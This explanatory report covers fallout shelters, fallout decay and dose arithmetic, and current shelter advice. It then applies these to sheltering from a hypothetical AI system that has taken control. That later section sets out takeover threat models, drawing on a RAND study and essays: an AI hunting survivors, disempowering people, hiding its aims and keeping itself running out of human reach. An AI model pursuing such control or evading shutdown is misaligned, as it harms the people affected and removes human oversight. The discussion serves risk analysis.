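# Fallout shelters and threats that do not fade: how long people could shelter from an AI system that keeps control

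## What a fallout shelter was built to do

A fallout shelter is a space with walls and a roof heavy enough to protect people from the radiation of fallout, the radioactive dust that settles after a nuclear explosion near the ground. Many governments prepared these shelters during the Cold War, often in the basements and inner rooms of ordinary buildings. In the United States, public shelters held supplies for about two weeks. Planners could choose such a short stay because fallout weakens at a known rate, so going outside becomes safer the longer people wait.

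Some dangers do not fade over time as fallout does. An occupying army can stay for decades. A more extreme case, so far hypothetical, is an AI system that takes and keeps control of a society's weapons, industry and communications. To judge how long people could shelter from such a system, we need to know what Cold War shelters did for their occupants and what they left for others to do.

### Fallout and gamma rays

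When a nuclear weapon explodes near the ground, the rising cloud draws up large amounts of soil and debris, some of which vaporises and some of which melts. As the cloud cools, radioactive elements from the explosion become part of the particles, which then fall back to earth. The Office of Civil Defense's *Shelter Management Textbook* (1967), which the US Defense Department used to train people to run public shelters, gives this account of fallout. It says the danger area from a single explosion might reach several hundred miles downwind and tens of miles across the wind.

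Larger fallout particles land first and closest to the explosion. *In Time of Emergency* (1968), an Office of Civil Defense handbook for citizens, estimates that fallout could arrive within 15 to 30 minutes close to an explosion, but might take five to ten hours or more to reach a town 100 or 200 miles away. An explosion high in the air produces far less local fallout, although it can spread blast and heat damage over a wider area.

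Fallout in dangerous amounts is visible and looks like sand or grains of salt. It gives off alpha particles, beta particles and gamma rays. The alpha radiation is too slight to matter to someone in a shelter. Beta particles cannot get through heavy clothing, and do harm mainly when fallout stays on the skin or is swallowed. Gamma rays, which are much like X-rays, pass through clothing, skin and thin walls and damage cells deep in the body. Gamma rays from fallout on the ground and roofs can therefore kill a person outdoors who has not touched or breathed in any of it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads US planning for a nuclear detonation, still treats this external exposure as the primary hazard in *Nuclear Detonation Preparedness* (2024), a collection of ready-made messages to the public.

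Cold War guidance measured gamma exposure in roentgens (R). For a dose received quickly, the Office of Civil Defense expected 80 to 120 R to make 5 to 10 per cent of people vomit for about a day. Around 300 R would kill about a fifth of those exposed, 400 to 500 R about half, and 1,000 R probably everyone. About 600 R received in less than three days would probably kill almost anyone, but the same dose spread evenly over a year would cause no serious illness, though it might have longer-term effects. Since fallout gives off most of its radiation early, a shelter is most useful in the first hours and days.

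### What a protection factor of 40 means

People indoors receive a lower dose when they are farther from the fallout particles and have more heavy material between them and the particles. The middle of a large building is safer than a room by the outside wall because it is farther from the particles. Four inches of concrete shield about as well as seven inches of earth, 14 inches of books or 18 inches of wood, according to the Office of Civil Defense handbook, so householders could improvise shielding from whatever heavy materials were nearby.

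Engineers combine both effects in the protection factor, which is the outdoor dose divided by the dose inside the shelter. The standard for American public shelters was 40. If fallout would give a person in the open 4,000 R over two weeks, several times a lethal dose, the same person in a shelter with a protection factor of 40 would receive 4,000 ÷ 40 = 100 R. The Office of Civil Defense thought a good shelter could keep the two-week dose below that level in most fallout areas. A dose of 100 R might make a few people sick for a day, and fewer if it builds up slowly.

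About 6 cm of concrete or 9 cm of packed earth cuts gamma radiation by half. Five halvings reduce it by a factor of 32 and six by a factor of 64, so a factor of 40 takes a little over five halvings. That is roughly 32 cm of concrete or 48 cm of earth, ignoring distance and openings. Three feet of earth gives ten halvings, a factor of about 1,000.

The protection factor is an average for a building, and protection can differ widely within one shelter. The textbook advised taking meter readings once fallout had arrived, crowding people into the best-protected part, and letting them spread out again as the radiation fell. A factor of 100 means that people inside receive a hundredth of the outdoor dose. *The history of fallout shelters in the United States*, an article from ORAU, the nonprofit contractor that keeps a museum of radiation, wrongly says it means they are 100 times more likely to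 survive. If the outdoor dose is small, people would survive without the shelter, and if it is large enough, even a hundredth of it may kill them.

### Blast shelters and command bunkers

A fallout shelter can be a basement, an inner corridor, a subway tunnel or a covered trench in the yard. It does not have to be airtight, and a building with minor damage will still work if it is structurally sound. The popular picture of a steel door and an underground concrete vault better fits two other kinds of structure.

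A blast shelter has to survive the explosion's pressure wave, violent winds, ground shock and fire, and, at close range, the burst of radiation that a weapon gives off in its first minute. It is much harder and more expensive to build than a fallout shelter. *Civil Defense Home Shelters* (Evans, 1990), a thesis by a US Air Force major, repeats a rough estimate that sheltering the whole American population would take 160 million places with blast protection in the areas likely to be hit and 90 million with only fallout protection elsewhere. The United States never built anything like this. The shelter managers' textbook covers only shelters without blast protection, and it warns managers against stacking up makeshift barriers indoors because a blast would send them flying.

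A command bunker is meant to keep a government or military staff working. Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado is the best-known American example. Yugoslavia built one near Konjic, in what is now Bosnia and Herzegovina, for President Tito and up to 350 of his inner circle, with living quarters, conference rooms and planning offices. A command bunker needs a lasting power supply, communications and a staff, while the ordinary fallout shelter had to keep people alive and in reasonable order until someone else took over.

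### The American programme

The ORAU article dates the large American effort to 1961, when Congress voted more than $169 million for shelters. Most of the work was finding space in existing buildings. From August of that year, the Office of Civil Defense sent out questionnaires about schools, hospitals, offices and other public buildings, looking for structures that could hold at least 50 people with a protection factor of 100. It would also consider weaker buildings if it could improve them, and by the time of the 1967 textbook the required protection factor had fallen to 40.

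Once a building qualified, local civil defence officials received federal supplies for it: food and water for two weeks, sanitation and medical kits, and instruments for measuring radiation. The office also negotiated a contract for 400,000 outdoor signs and a million indoor ones, in a yellow-and-black design recognisable from 200 feet away.

The survey found shelter space much faster than the programme stocked it. By November 1963, according to Evans, the survey had identified 110 million places. Owners had approved 70 million of these for immediate use, and 14 million, about one in eight of the total, had been stocked. Evans attributed the programme's weakness to cost and limited political support. No president gave civil defence more than moderate backing, and Congress appropriated only a fraction of the money it had authorised. The programme ended by the late 1970s, and many of the rooms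 became storage space. Their walls would still stop gamma rays, but the rooms may no longer hold food.

These shelters were never used in a nuclear attack. Their planners learned about life inside from studies of wartime and disaster, and from experiments in which groups of volunteers lived in shelters for up to two weeks.

### A place to wait

The two-week figure was a cautious estimate based on the decay of fallout. The 1968 handbook told citizens to expect a stay of two or three days in some places and as long as two weeks in others. The textbook advises managers to estimate two weeks early on if they have too few readings to go by.

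The Office of Civil Defense defined the shelter manager's mission as returning as many people as possible to the post-attack world, fit in body and mind to help rebuild society. Managers were to act as an extension of local government until its organised units could take charge again. The quiet middle part of the stay was for training people for life afterwards, and managers were told to expect both impatience and dread as the day to leave approached. They were to coordinate the timing of the exit with a local control centre, which would have radiation readings from the surrounding area. Even after the exit, the shelter might stay open for a while as a place to sleep and eat while recovery began.

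Citizens heard the same thing in plainer words. They should stay inside until the authorities told them to come out, probably by radio. The Office of Civil Defense assured them that the country would still have enough food and water for the survivors, and that districts that ran short would get supplies from others. Help would also come from every level of government and from nearby military units.

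The shelter also depended on the outside world during the stay. In one of the textbook's worked problems, a shelter has water for 50 people but holds 200. The manager has to decide when to send a team out for more, weighing how long the water will last, how long people can live without it and how many trips the team must make against the radiation dose the team will take. Radiation is the main risk, and nothing in the problem reacts to the team or can follow it back to the shelter. The fallout will be weaker the next day whether or not anyone goes out.

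The stock of crackers and water was only one part of a larger system. The plan also relied on things outside the shelter, including instruments and people to read them, a radio station, a functioning government, and food in other districts. Some of this was surely optimistic about life after a large nuclear war. But the plan was coherent, because radiation from fallout drops quickly, so each part only had to last, or recover, within a short period.

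### What officials advise now

Current American advice is to shelter for hours or days. FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* (2022), reissued in 2023 without substantive changes, advises people to get into the nearest adequate shelter and plan to stay for at least 12 to 24 hours. "Adequate" means heavy construction that cuts the fallout dose by a factor of 10 or more, whereas the old standard required a factor of 40. Basements, parking garages and the centres of large buildings usually qualify, but cars and single-storey wooden houses without basements do not.

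Under the guidance, people in a dangerous fallout area should leave a building with a protection factor of 2 within 30 minutes of the detonation if they can reach an adequate shelter within 15 minutes. In a building with a factor of 4, it makes sense to wait an hour or two before leaving. FEMA's planners call shelter "inherently a short-term response". They put the best total stay at a few hours to several days, depending on the local dose rate and the dose people would receive on the way out, and expect officials to follow it with staged evacuations.

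The public version of this advice is "get inside, stay inside, stay tuned." FEMA's draft phone alert for the first minutes after a confirmed nuclear detonation tells people to prepare to stay inside for at least 24 hours, unless officials instruct otherwise or the building is at risk of fire or collapse. *Preparing for a Radiation Emergency*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives the same 24 hours because radioactive material weakens with time.

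Fallout decays at the same rate as it did in 1967. The most likely reason the recommended stay is now shorter is that planners assume a different kind of attack. The Cold War handbooks assumed a national war that would leave fallout on most of the country, with nowhere obvious to go. Today's guidance grew out of planning for a single small terrorist weapon. FEMA has since widened it to cover larger weapons and attacks by states, but its planners still count on much of the infrastructure outside the damaged zones being intact, and on responders being able to lead people there.

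European governments plan for longer but still limited interruptions. In March 2025 the European Commission's Preparedness Union Strategy called for households to keep at least 72 hours of essential supplies for any kind of emergency. Finland requires shelters in larger buildings. Swiss law entitles every inhabitant to a shelter place near home, and by 2006 the country had about 8.6 million places, more than its population. Swiss authorities once stocked large communal shelters with enough food and fuel for over four months, far longer than the American two weeks. Most Swiss residential shelters no longer hold the food and water for a long stay, and many are now used as wine cellars or gyms.

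### A danger that does not fade

A planner can stock a shelter for 24 hours, 72 hours, two weeks or four months. In each case, the planner assumes that by the end it will be safer outside or help will have arrived.

That presumption does not hold for a persistent adversary, which is an agent that stays able to harm survivors, and may search for them, with no known end date. The agent could be a hostile state or an occupying force, but this report focuses on an AI system that has taken control and keeps it, so that no government or army can overrule it or switch it off. Such a system might hunt for people in shelters or take no interest in them. Unlike fallout, it does not become less dangerous on a predictable schedule, and it may react to what the people in the shelter do.

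Several features of the Cold War design may no longer work if waiting does not make the outside safer. Planners marked shelters with signs because being easy to find did not make a shelter more vulnerable to fallout. They relied on radio announcements to tell people when to leave, and expected people to go outside for water if it ran low. They stocked supplies for two weeks because that was usually long enough. Thick walls and stored food would still be of some use to people hiding from a persistent adversary, but planners had judged them sufficient because the radiation from fallout would decay.

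## Why two weeks: how fallout decays and when people could leave

Fallout loses strength quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A day after a nuclear explosion, the dose rate (the exposure per hour at a given place) is about a fortieth of its value one hour after the explosion. After two weeks it is about a thousandth. Cold War planners relied on this pattern when they stocked shelters for two weeks, but how long people would have needed to stay depended on how contaminated their area was. People in lightly contaminated places could have gone about outdoors within days, while those in the worst places would have needed the shelter for two months or more.

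### Why the decay slows down

A radioactive isotope (a variety of a chemical element) loses half its radioactivity in a fixed time, its half-life. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so a quarter of it is left after 16 days and an eighth after 24. If fallout decayed like one isotope, a tenfold drop in radioactivity between the first hour and the seventh would mean another tenfold drop every six hours, and practically nothing would remain after two weeks.

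Fallout decays more slowly as it ages because it is a mixture of isotopes with different half-lives. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977), the standard American reference on the subject, lists more than 300 isotopes of 36 elements among the products of fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium atoms. Some have half-lives of seconds and others of many years. After an hour, an isotope with a half-life of one minute is almost gone, while one with a half-life of 30 years has barely begun to decay. At any moment, most of the radiation comes from isotopes whose half-lives are close to the age of the fallout. As the shorter-lived isotopes disappear, the mixture that remains takes longer, on average, to decay.

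A simple model shows roughly how fast fallout decays. Suppose fallout held as many atoms with half-lives between one and ten hours as between ten and 100 hours, and so on up the scale. Each group would take ten times as long to decay as the one before, so fallout ten times as old would have a tenth as many decays per hour. Short-lived isotopes also tend to release more energy in each decay. As a rule of thumb, the speed of this kind of decay rises with the fifth power of its energy, so the energy of a typical decay falls with time as t^−0.2. Together, these effects make the energy released per hour fall as t^−1 × t^−0.2 = t^−1.2. Real isotopes are less evenly spread, and the close match with observed fallout is partly luck. A more careful calculation along these lines, published in 1948, agreed well with experiment.

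Planners therefore used this approximation, with t in hours since the explosion:

dose rate = one-hour rate × t^−1.2

The one-hour rate is the outdoor dose rate one hour after the explosion. Where the fallout arrived later, people can still calculate this reference value by working backwards from a later reading. Since 7^1.2 is about 10.3, the dose rate falls about tenfold each time the age of the fallout increases sevenfold, which is known as the 7/10 rule. The Office of Civil Defense gave shelter managers the example of 300 R per hour at one hour, which drops to about 30 at seven hours, 3 at two days (7 × 7 hours) and 0.3 at two weeks (7 × 7 × 7 hours). The first tenfold drop takes six hours, the second 42 and the third 294, or a little over 12 days.

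Glasstone and Dolan consider the 7/10 rule accurate to within about 25 per cent for the first two weeks and within a factor of two for about six months. After that, fallout decays much faster than the rule predicts. The rule applies only if all the fallout has landed and none of it moves afterwards, so they recommend repeated measurements in any emergency.

### Adding up the dose

To get the total dose, one has to add up a dose rate that keeps changing. For a person in the open from one hour after the explosion until hour t, integrating the decay law gives

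outdoor dose = 5 × one-hour rate × (1 − t^−0.2)

The 5 comes from dividing by 0.2, the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1. As t grows, t^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches but never exceeds five times the one-hour rate. With an exponent of 1 or less, the total would grow without limit.

For a one-hour rate of 1,000 R per hour, the formula gives a total dose in the open of about 2,350 R by the end of the first day, 3,200 R by the end of the first week and 3,440 R by the end of the second. In a shelter with a protection factor of 40, the two-week dose would be 3,440 ÷ 40 = 86 R, which just meets the Office of Civil Defense's aim of keeping people below 100 R. The same shelter would meet that aim for one-hour rates up to about 1,160 R per hour. At 3,000 R per hour, people in it would receive about 258 R in two weeks, enough to make most of them ill and kill some.

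Fallout that arrives later gives a smaller dose, because it has already partly decayed in the air. If it lands five hours after the explosion, with everything else unchanged, the two-week dose in the shelter falls from 86 R to about 52 R.

A rate of 1,000 R per hour is high but realistic for a large weapon exploding near the ground. Glasstone and Dolan calculate that the fission products from one kiloton of explosive energy, spread evenly over a square mile of perfectly flat ground, would give about 2,900 rads per hour one hour after the explosion. (For gamma rays, a rad is close to a roentgen.) Their chapter *Residual Nuclear Radiation and Fallout* reduces such figures by 30 per cent for moderately rough terrain and estimates that 40 to 70 per cent of the radioactivity from a land explosion comes down in the first day. If half the products landed locally and spread out evenly, a megaton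 of fission could therefore leave about 1,000 square miles at 1,000 R per hour. Real fallout is patchy, with much higher rates near the explosion and lower ones farther away.

According to the formula, 69 per cent of the total outdoor dose after the first hour arrives within two weeks. The true share is higher, because the formula overestimates the dose after six months. The chapter's dose table, which follows the calculated decay of the actual mixture, implies about 80 per cent. The two methods agree closely on the dose during the first two weeks but differ on the dose after that. If the rate at one hour is 1,000 R per hour, the later dose is about 1,560 R by the formula and nearer 800 R by the table.

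Either way, a good deal of radiation remains after two weeks. In this example, someone who then lived entirely in the open would receive about 120 R more during the third week. Anyone leaving the shelter at two weeks would still have to spend most of the day indoors.

### The table for going outside

The Office of Civil Defense gave managers a table of limits on outdoor activity to use when they could not reach the local control centre. The first two columns below give those limits. The other three use the decay law to show how long each stage would last, counting from the explosion, in places with different one-hour rates.

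| Outdoor dose rate (R per hour) | What people could do | One-hour rate 300 | One-hour rate 1,000 | One-hour rate 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | Leave only to escape fire, collapse, thirst or a very poor shelter | until 2.5 hours | until 7 hours | until 17 hours |
| 10 to 100 | Go out for a few minutes, for tasks that cannot wait another day | until 17 hours | until 2 days | until 5 days |
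| 2 to 10 | Go out for less than an hour a day, taking turns at the most essential tasks | until 2.7 days | until 7 days | until 18 days |
| 0.5 to 2 | Go out for up to a few hours a day for essential purposes | until 9 days | until 23 days | until 59 days |
| Below 0.5 | Take no special precautions, but sleep in the shelter | after 9 days | after 23 days | after 59 days |

After two weeks, people in the first place could move about freely by day. In the second, the dose rate would be about 0.9 R per hour, low enough for a few hours outside. In the third, it would be 2.8 R per hour, low enough for an urgent errand. The default estimate of two weeks suited the textbook's example of 300 R per hour, but people in many places could leave sooner, and those in the worst places would have to stay longer.

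Managers also had to consider the fallout's age. A reading of 2 R per hour after one day is much less worrying than the same reading after a week, because day-old fallout is still decaying much faster. By the decay law, a person who stayed in the open for the week following the reading would receive about 82 R if it was taken after one day and 217 R if it was taken after a week. The Office of Civil Defense told managers to relax the limits somewhat when the fallout was young and tighten them when it was old. A low reading after a week also meant that people had probably already received a larger dose.

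People needed instruments to use the table because they cannot see or feel radiation. Federally stocked shelters had a survey meter, the CD V-715, which measured high gamma dose rates, and dosimeters, which recorded a person's total dose. The Office of Civil Defense compared the two instruments to a car's speedometer and its mileage counter. Monitors were to take readings throughout the shelter and record the group's exposure, with individual records for anyone who went outside. A dose rate of 10 R per hour inside the shelter, or a total of 75 R within two days, counted as an emergency that could injure or kill people unless the manager acted.

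Without instruments, managers could put a white plate or cloth outside the door and watch for particles, or shine a torch into the air at night. This might tell them that fallout had arrived, but they would need a radio broadcast to learn how strong it was. Cresson Kearny, a civil defence researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, designed a radiation meter that households could build themselves. His *Nuclear War Survival Skills* (1987) says untrained people can make one in a few hours from common household materials if they have his instructions and patterns. He was not a neutral judge of his own invention, but few households had any other way of knowing when to come out.

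Dose limits still applied after people left the shelter. The Office of Civil Defense wanted people doing emergency work to keep their total dose, including what they had received in the shelter, below 200 R in the first month, and it set a weekly limit for the next five months. Recovery would therefore have begun with people working short shifts outdoors and returning to the shelter to sleep.

### Working out how long a trip can last

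Someone who needs water or medicine wants to know how many minutes they can spend outside. Clardy (1983), in *The Mathematical Basis of Exposure Control Calculations*, sets out the answer. Clardy, a US Air Force lieutenant, calls it a stay time, although he means time spent outside the shelter rather than in it. He starts with the maximum dose a person may receive and subtracts what they have already had. If D is the dose that remains, R the current outdoor rate and t the hours since the explosion, the longest trip is

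time outside = t × [(1 − D ÷ (5 × R × t))^−5 − 1]

If the dose rate was 1,000 R per hour one hour after the explosion, a person willing to accept 10 R on a trip outside could, by the equation, stay out for about 27 minutes after one day, an hour after two days, nearly five hours after a week and 11 hours after two weeks. After the first few days, dividing 10 by the current dose rate gives almost the same answer, because the radiation hardly changes during the trip.

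In the equation, 5 × R × t is the total dose that the formula predicts from that moment on. If D is larger than this, the equation sets no limit on the trip, because the person could stay outside permanently without using up the allowance. For a trip planned in advance, Clardy also subtracts the dose the person will receive in the shelter before setting out. That dose depends on the shelter's protection factor.

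His main complaint about existing methods was that they assumed an exponent of exactly 1.2. *Residual Nuclear Radiation and Fallout* reports that measurements from weapons tests sometimes needed exponents as low as 0.9 or as high as 2.0, and that the best value could change over time after the same explosion. Small differences in the exponent matter over a long wait. If the outdoor rate is 1,000 R per hour one hour after the explosion, it falls to 0.5 R per hour in 14 days with an exponent of 1.3, 23 days with 1.2, and 42 days with 1.1.

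Clardy therefore generalised his equations to any exponent n and showed how to estimate n from three readings, even when nobody knows the time of the explosion. The quantity R^(−1/n) increases linearly with time, so if monitors take the readings at equal intervals, the correct n puts the middle value of R^(−1/n) halfway between the other two. Knowing n also lets them work out when the explosion happened. Clardy solved for n by successive approximation on a programmable calculator.

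Readings of 63.1, 27.5 and 16.9 R per hour, taken ten hours apart, fit a decay exponent of 1.2 and an explosion ten hours before the first reading. The method is sensitive to small errors. If the middle reading were 27.1 instead of 27.5, the best fit would be an exponent of 1.1, and the predicted wait for the rate to fall to 0.5 R per hour would grow from 23 days to 29. People using a field meter could easily make an error of that size. They could correct the forecast by taking more readings over the following days, and a wrong forecast would do little harm if they checked the rate again before leaving.

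### When it pays to leave early

People in a poor shelter keep receiving radiation while they wait for the outdoor rate to fall, so they may do better to move to a more protective building if one is close by. Leaving too early means crossing open ground while the radiation is strongest, but if they wait too long, they will already have received most of the dose through thin walls.

Michael Dillon, a scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, studied this trade-off for a single low-yield weapon exploding in a city in *Determining optimal fallout shelter times following a nuclear detonation* (2014). He estimated that getting people into adequate shelter quickly could save 10,000 to 100,000 of them from fatal exposure. According to Science News' *In a nuclear attack, there’s no avoiding the brutal math*, Dillon advised people in a poor shelter, such as a wooden house without a basement,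 to move at once if they could reach a building with a protection factor of 10 or more within five minutes. For longer trips, Live Science's *Nuclear Attack Aftermath* reports that he gave people up to half an hour after the explosion to reach good shelter, provided the journey took no more than 15 minutes.

The decay law alone gives much the same answer. Suppose the fallout is already on the ground and equally strong along the route. If the poor shelter has protection factor P and the better one has protection factor Q, the total dose is lowest when

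outdoor rate on arrival ÷ outdoor rate on departure = (1 − 1/P) ÷ (1 − 1/Q)

If a building with a protection factor of 10 is a 15-minute walk away, someone in a house with a factor of 2 should leave about 24 minutes after the explosion, and someone in a house with a factor of 4 should wait about an hour and a half. If the walk takes only five minutes, the best time to leave the house with a factor of 2 is eight minutes after the explosion, which in practice means leaving immediately.

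In this equation, the best departure time does not depend on the strength of the fallout, because doubling the strength doubles the dose from every choice. People without a radiation meter can therefore still follow the rule, but they need accurate estimates of how well each building blocks radiation and how long the walk will take.

The same reasoning explains part of the difference between Cold War and modern advice. If people in a shelter with a protection factor of 40 can reach clean ground after an hour's journey through fallout, they receive the lowest total dose by leaving after about two days. If the journey takes three hours, they should wait about six days. A two-week stay makes more sense when no clean ground is within reach, as in a national nuclear war.

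Other researchers have been wary of early departures. Sandia National Laboratories (2009) found that a long stay gave the most dependable protection wherever good shelter existed. Leaving at the right moment could greatly reduce the dose for people in weak shelters under heavy fallout, but it was risky because the fallout and the route were uncertain, and only a fairly small fraction of a city's population stood to gain much. An Army training lesson, *Compute The Optimum Time Of Time Of Exit From A Fallout Area*, advises commanders that staying and improving a shelter is generally better than evacuating if it gives any appreciable protection. This fits with Dillon's findings, since his advice to move early is for people in poor shelter. In *Key Response Planning Factors*, Buddemeier and Dillon (2009) advised people to get into adequate shelter before the fallout arrives, then evacuate once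 there is enough information to do it safely.

### Where the schedule fails

All these calculations assume that fallout arrives once and then decays. A second attack can prolong the wait. Suppose a place has a one-hour rate of 1,000 R per hour from a first explosion and receives the same amount of fallout again ten days later. The outdoor rate would not fall to 0.5 R per hour until about day 47, instead of day 23. Every further attack would add more delay. Each deposit would decay as predictably as before, but people in the shelter could not know when the last one would come, because the attacker would decide that.

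The type of weapon also matters, because neutrons from the explosion make some of the bomb's own material radioactive. *Residual Nuclear Radiation and Fallout* estimates that this can account for up to 40 per cent of the activity between 20 hours and two weeks. Wind and rain carry particles away from some places and concentrate them in others. People can lower radiation levels faster by sweeping fallout away or covering it with earth, though they receive a dose while doing it.

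The faster decay after about six months makes it easier for people to return to normal life outdoors, but by then the main worry is radioactive material in food rather than gamma rays from the ground. Caesium-137 and strontium-90 have half-lives of about 30 and 29 years, so each takes roughly a century to fall to a tenth. Plants can take up both from the soil. Caesium then reaches people in meat, milk and crops, and strontium, which resembles calcium, settles in their bones. Iodine-131 also gets into milk, but its half-life is eight days, so it is almost gone after three months.

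Some of this contamination can increase while people wait. A large explosion carries fine particles into the stratosphere, where they may stay for a year or more before coming down in rain and snow. After the large American and Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962, the amount of strontium-90 on the ground kept rising sharply through 1965. For decades, survivors of a nuclear war would have to consider contamination when choosing farmland and food. They would not have to stay in a shelter all that time, because the radiation outside can be too weak to make people ill even where the soil makes crops unsafe to eat.

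A cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon containing ordinary cobalt, could keep people inside for much longer. The cobalt absorbs neutrons from the explosion and becomes cobalt-60, which gives off strong gamma rays and has a half-life of about 5.3 years. Two weeks after the explosion, it would still have more than 99 per cent of its radioactivity. No state is known to have built a cobalt bomb for use in war, although weapons designers have added small amounts of other elements to test devices to trace the fallout.

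Suppose cobalt-60 gave an outdoor rate of 10 R per hour. Ordinary fallout that gave 1,000 R per hour one hour after the explosion would fall to that rate after two days, and to 0.5 R per hour three weeks later. With cobalt-60, the drop from 10 to 0.5 would take about 23 years. People in a shelter with a protection factor of 40 would receive 6 R a day, or about 2,000 R in the first year, which is likely to be fatal even spread over that time. They would need much thicker walls and supplies for years, unless they could cross to cleaner ground. Such a trip would at least be possible, since each hour in the open would expose them to 10 R, and it would not make the cobalt any more dangerous to those who stayed behind.

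Cobalt-60 would make a two-week shelter useless, but its occupants could still use the half-life and a single radiation reading to calculate how long to wait. The radiation would fall by half every 5.3 years regardless of what they did, even if they lit fires or called for help by radio.

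## Would an AI system in control remain a danger to people in shelters?

An AI system that had taken control could endanger people in shelters for as long as it kept running. But it might ignore a few survivors, or break down because nobody was left to repair its power stations. It might also leave people alone for years and then make the land around them uninhabitable. People could not use a half-life to estimate how long the danger would last, as they could with cobalt-60, because it would depend on the system's goals, what it built and whether it still needed human workers.

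Researchers who disagree about whether anyone would survive an AI takeover are often picturing different situations. Five of these situations matter for shelter planning because the danger changes differently over time in each.

### Five situations outside the shelter

The worst case for a hidden group is that the system hunts survivors. The danger would last as long as the system has sensors and weapons, and it could grow as the system learns where people tend to hide. Thick walls and a large stock of food would help only if the shelter stayed hidden, and each extra year would give the system another chance to find it.

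A system with no interest in survivors could still kill them by taking over the land or energy they depend on, or by changing the climate. This danger would start low and grow with the system's industry. People who came out early might therefore have some good years of farming, while those who stayed in would use up their stores and come out to worse conditions. To keep protecting people, a shelter would have to become a permanent home with its own food, air and cooling.

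A system might instead rule people and leave most of them alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the lasting version of this permanent human disempowerment and note that people could survive it and even prosper materially. People outside would then have food, doctors and company, which people in the shelter would be giving up for their freedom. Coming out would amount to surrender, and its safety would depend on how the system treated people who had hidden from it. A long stay could count against them.

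An AI system that still needed people to run power stations and chip factories and to make repairs could fail if its takeover killed or scattered those workers. This case most resembles fallout, because the danger would shrink with time and people in a shelter with enough supplies could outlast it. They would still need a way to tell whether the machines had stopped for good.

Governments and armies could also still hold some territory and shut down parts of the AI system when they found them. The danger would then vary by place and with the fighting, as in an ordinary war. Sheltering for even a few weeks could be worthwhile, since help might come or people might be able to move to a safer district.

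The danger from an AI system can change over time. A system might fight for control, rule people while it needed their labour, replace them with robots, and then expand over the land they farmed. People who correctly judged it safe to leave a shelter in the first year could be in danger again by the twentieth.

### Beckstead's objection to refuges

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) asked when it would make sense to build refuges, places designed to keep a group alive through a global catastrophe. A refuge matters only if the catastrophe happens, the people inside survive, and they can then help civilisation recover when people outside could not do so alone. Beckstead reviewed the catastrophes that earlier writers had proposed and found that many failed one of these conditions.

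Some catastrophes, such as earthquakes and hurricanes, would leave so many survivors that nobody would need a refuge to rebuild. Others were "overkill", because people in the refuge would die too. Beckstead put runaway AI in this second group, along with alien invasion, arguing that such powerful hostile forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors".

This judgement is about a system that hunts people, and Beckstead did not discuss why a system would do that. His other categories fit more of the possible situations. He thought refuges would help little against very long-term environmental damage, which a system that took over the land or the climate would cause. He left totalitarian regimes out of his analysis, partly because refuges would do little about them, and refuges could be just as little help against an AI system that ruled people.

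Beckstead was more hopeful about refuges in a social collapse, when the people inside might benefit from being isolated and able to work together. A takeover that failed because its machines broke down could leave the world in that state. Even then, other groups might survive without a new refuge. American nuclear submarines carry crews of over 100 and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already know how to live without modern technology, and Beckstead thought it would be very hard for a catastrophe of the kind refuges could mitigate to kill all of them at once.

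### What the RAND study found

In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that AI could not cause extinction because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

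The team found that humanity's dispersal would make extinction much harder to cause. They thought the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads were too few to reach everyone or contaminate all the usable farmland. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team could not rule out extinction by a combination of diseases, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They considered greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide a true extinction threat. These gases could make all of Earth uninhabitable, and they last for hundreds or thousands of years, so the danger could continue long after the AI system had stopped.

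Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI could wipe out humanity only if it had that aim, controlled key physical systems, could persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and could keep operating without human maintainers. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's view that, once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

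The findings are less reassuring for people in a particular shelter than for humanity as a whole, because humanity could survive even if that shelter did not. If 800,000 out of eight billion people survived, a person picked at random would have had a one in 10,000 chance of being among them. People in an isolated, well-stocked shelter should do much better than that. According to the study, a small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

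Some people who work on existential risk replied that RAND had set the wrong test, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of its nine million people, or roughly one in 8,000. An AI system could likewise take control with far fewer deaths than extinction would require. Once its control was secure, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time, if that were its goal.

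This is a good reply to the argument from dispersal. Being spread out protects people from a single attack, because some of them will be out of reach, but it protects them much less from an adversary that can attack again at any time over the following centuries. Even so, a system in no hurry would still need machines that kept working and a reason to go on looking for people who were doing it no harm. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that any argument that AI would cause extinction has to explain why people would fail to intervene, adapt or preserve what they need, as well as how the disaster began.

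### Would the system bother to look?

An AI system's most obvious reason to look for survivors is that they might threaten its control. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online essay, suggests that people left alive might try to build a competing superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and that killing them would be easier than building a monitoring system good enough to stop them. This argument is weaker for 50 people in a cellar than for the billions alive at the time of a takeover, because the 50 have no chip factory, large supply of electricity or industry to provide either.

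AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about the risks of AI, makes a similar distinction. Its article *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts that an AI might not go out of its way to target people in remote places, at least as long as they did not start rebuilding human civilisation. This is a problem for refuges, because Beckstead's third condition was that the survivors help civilisation recover, and recovery would give the AI a reason to target them. A group might therefore be safe only while it stayed small, poor and inconspicuous.

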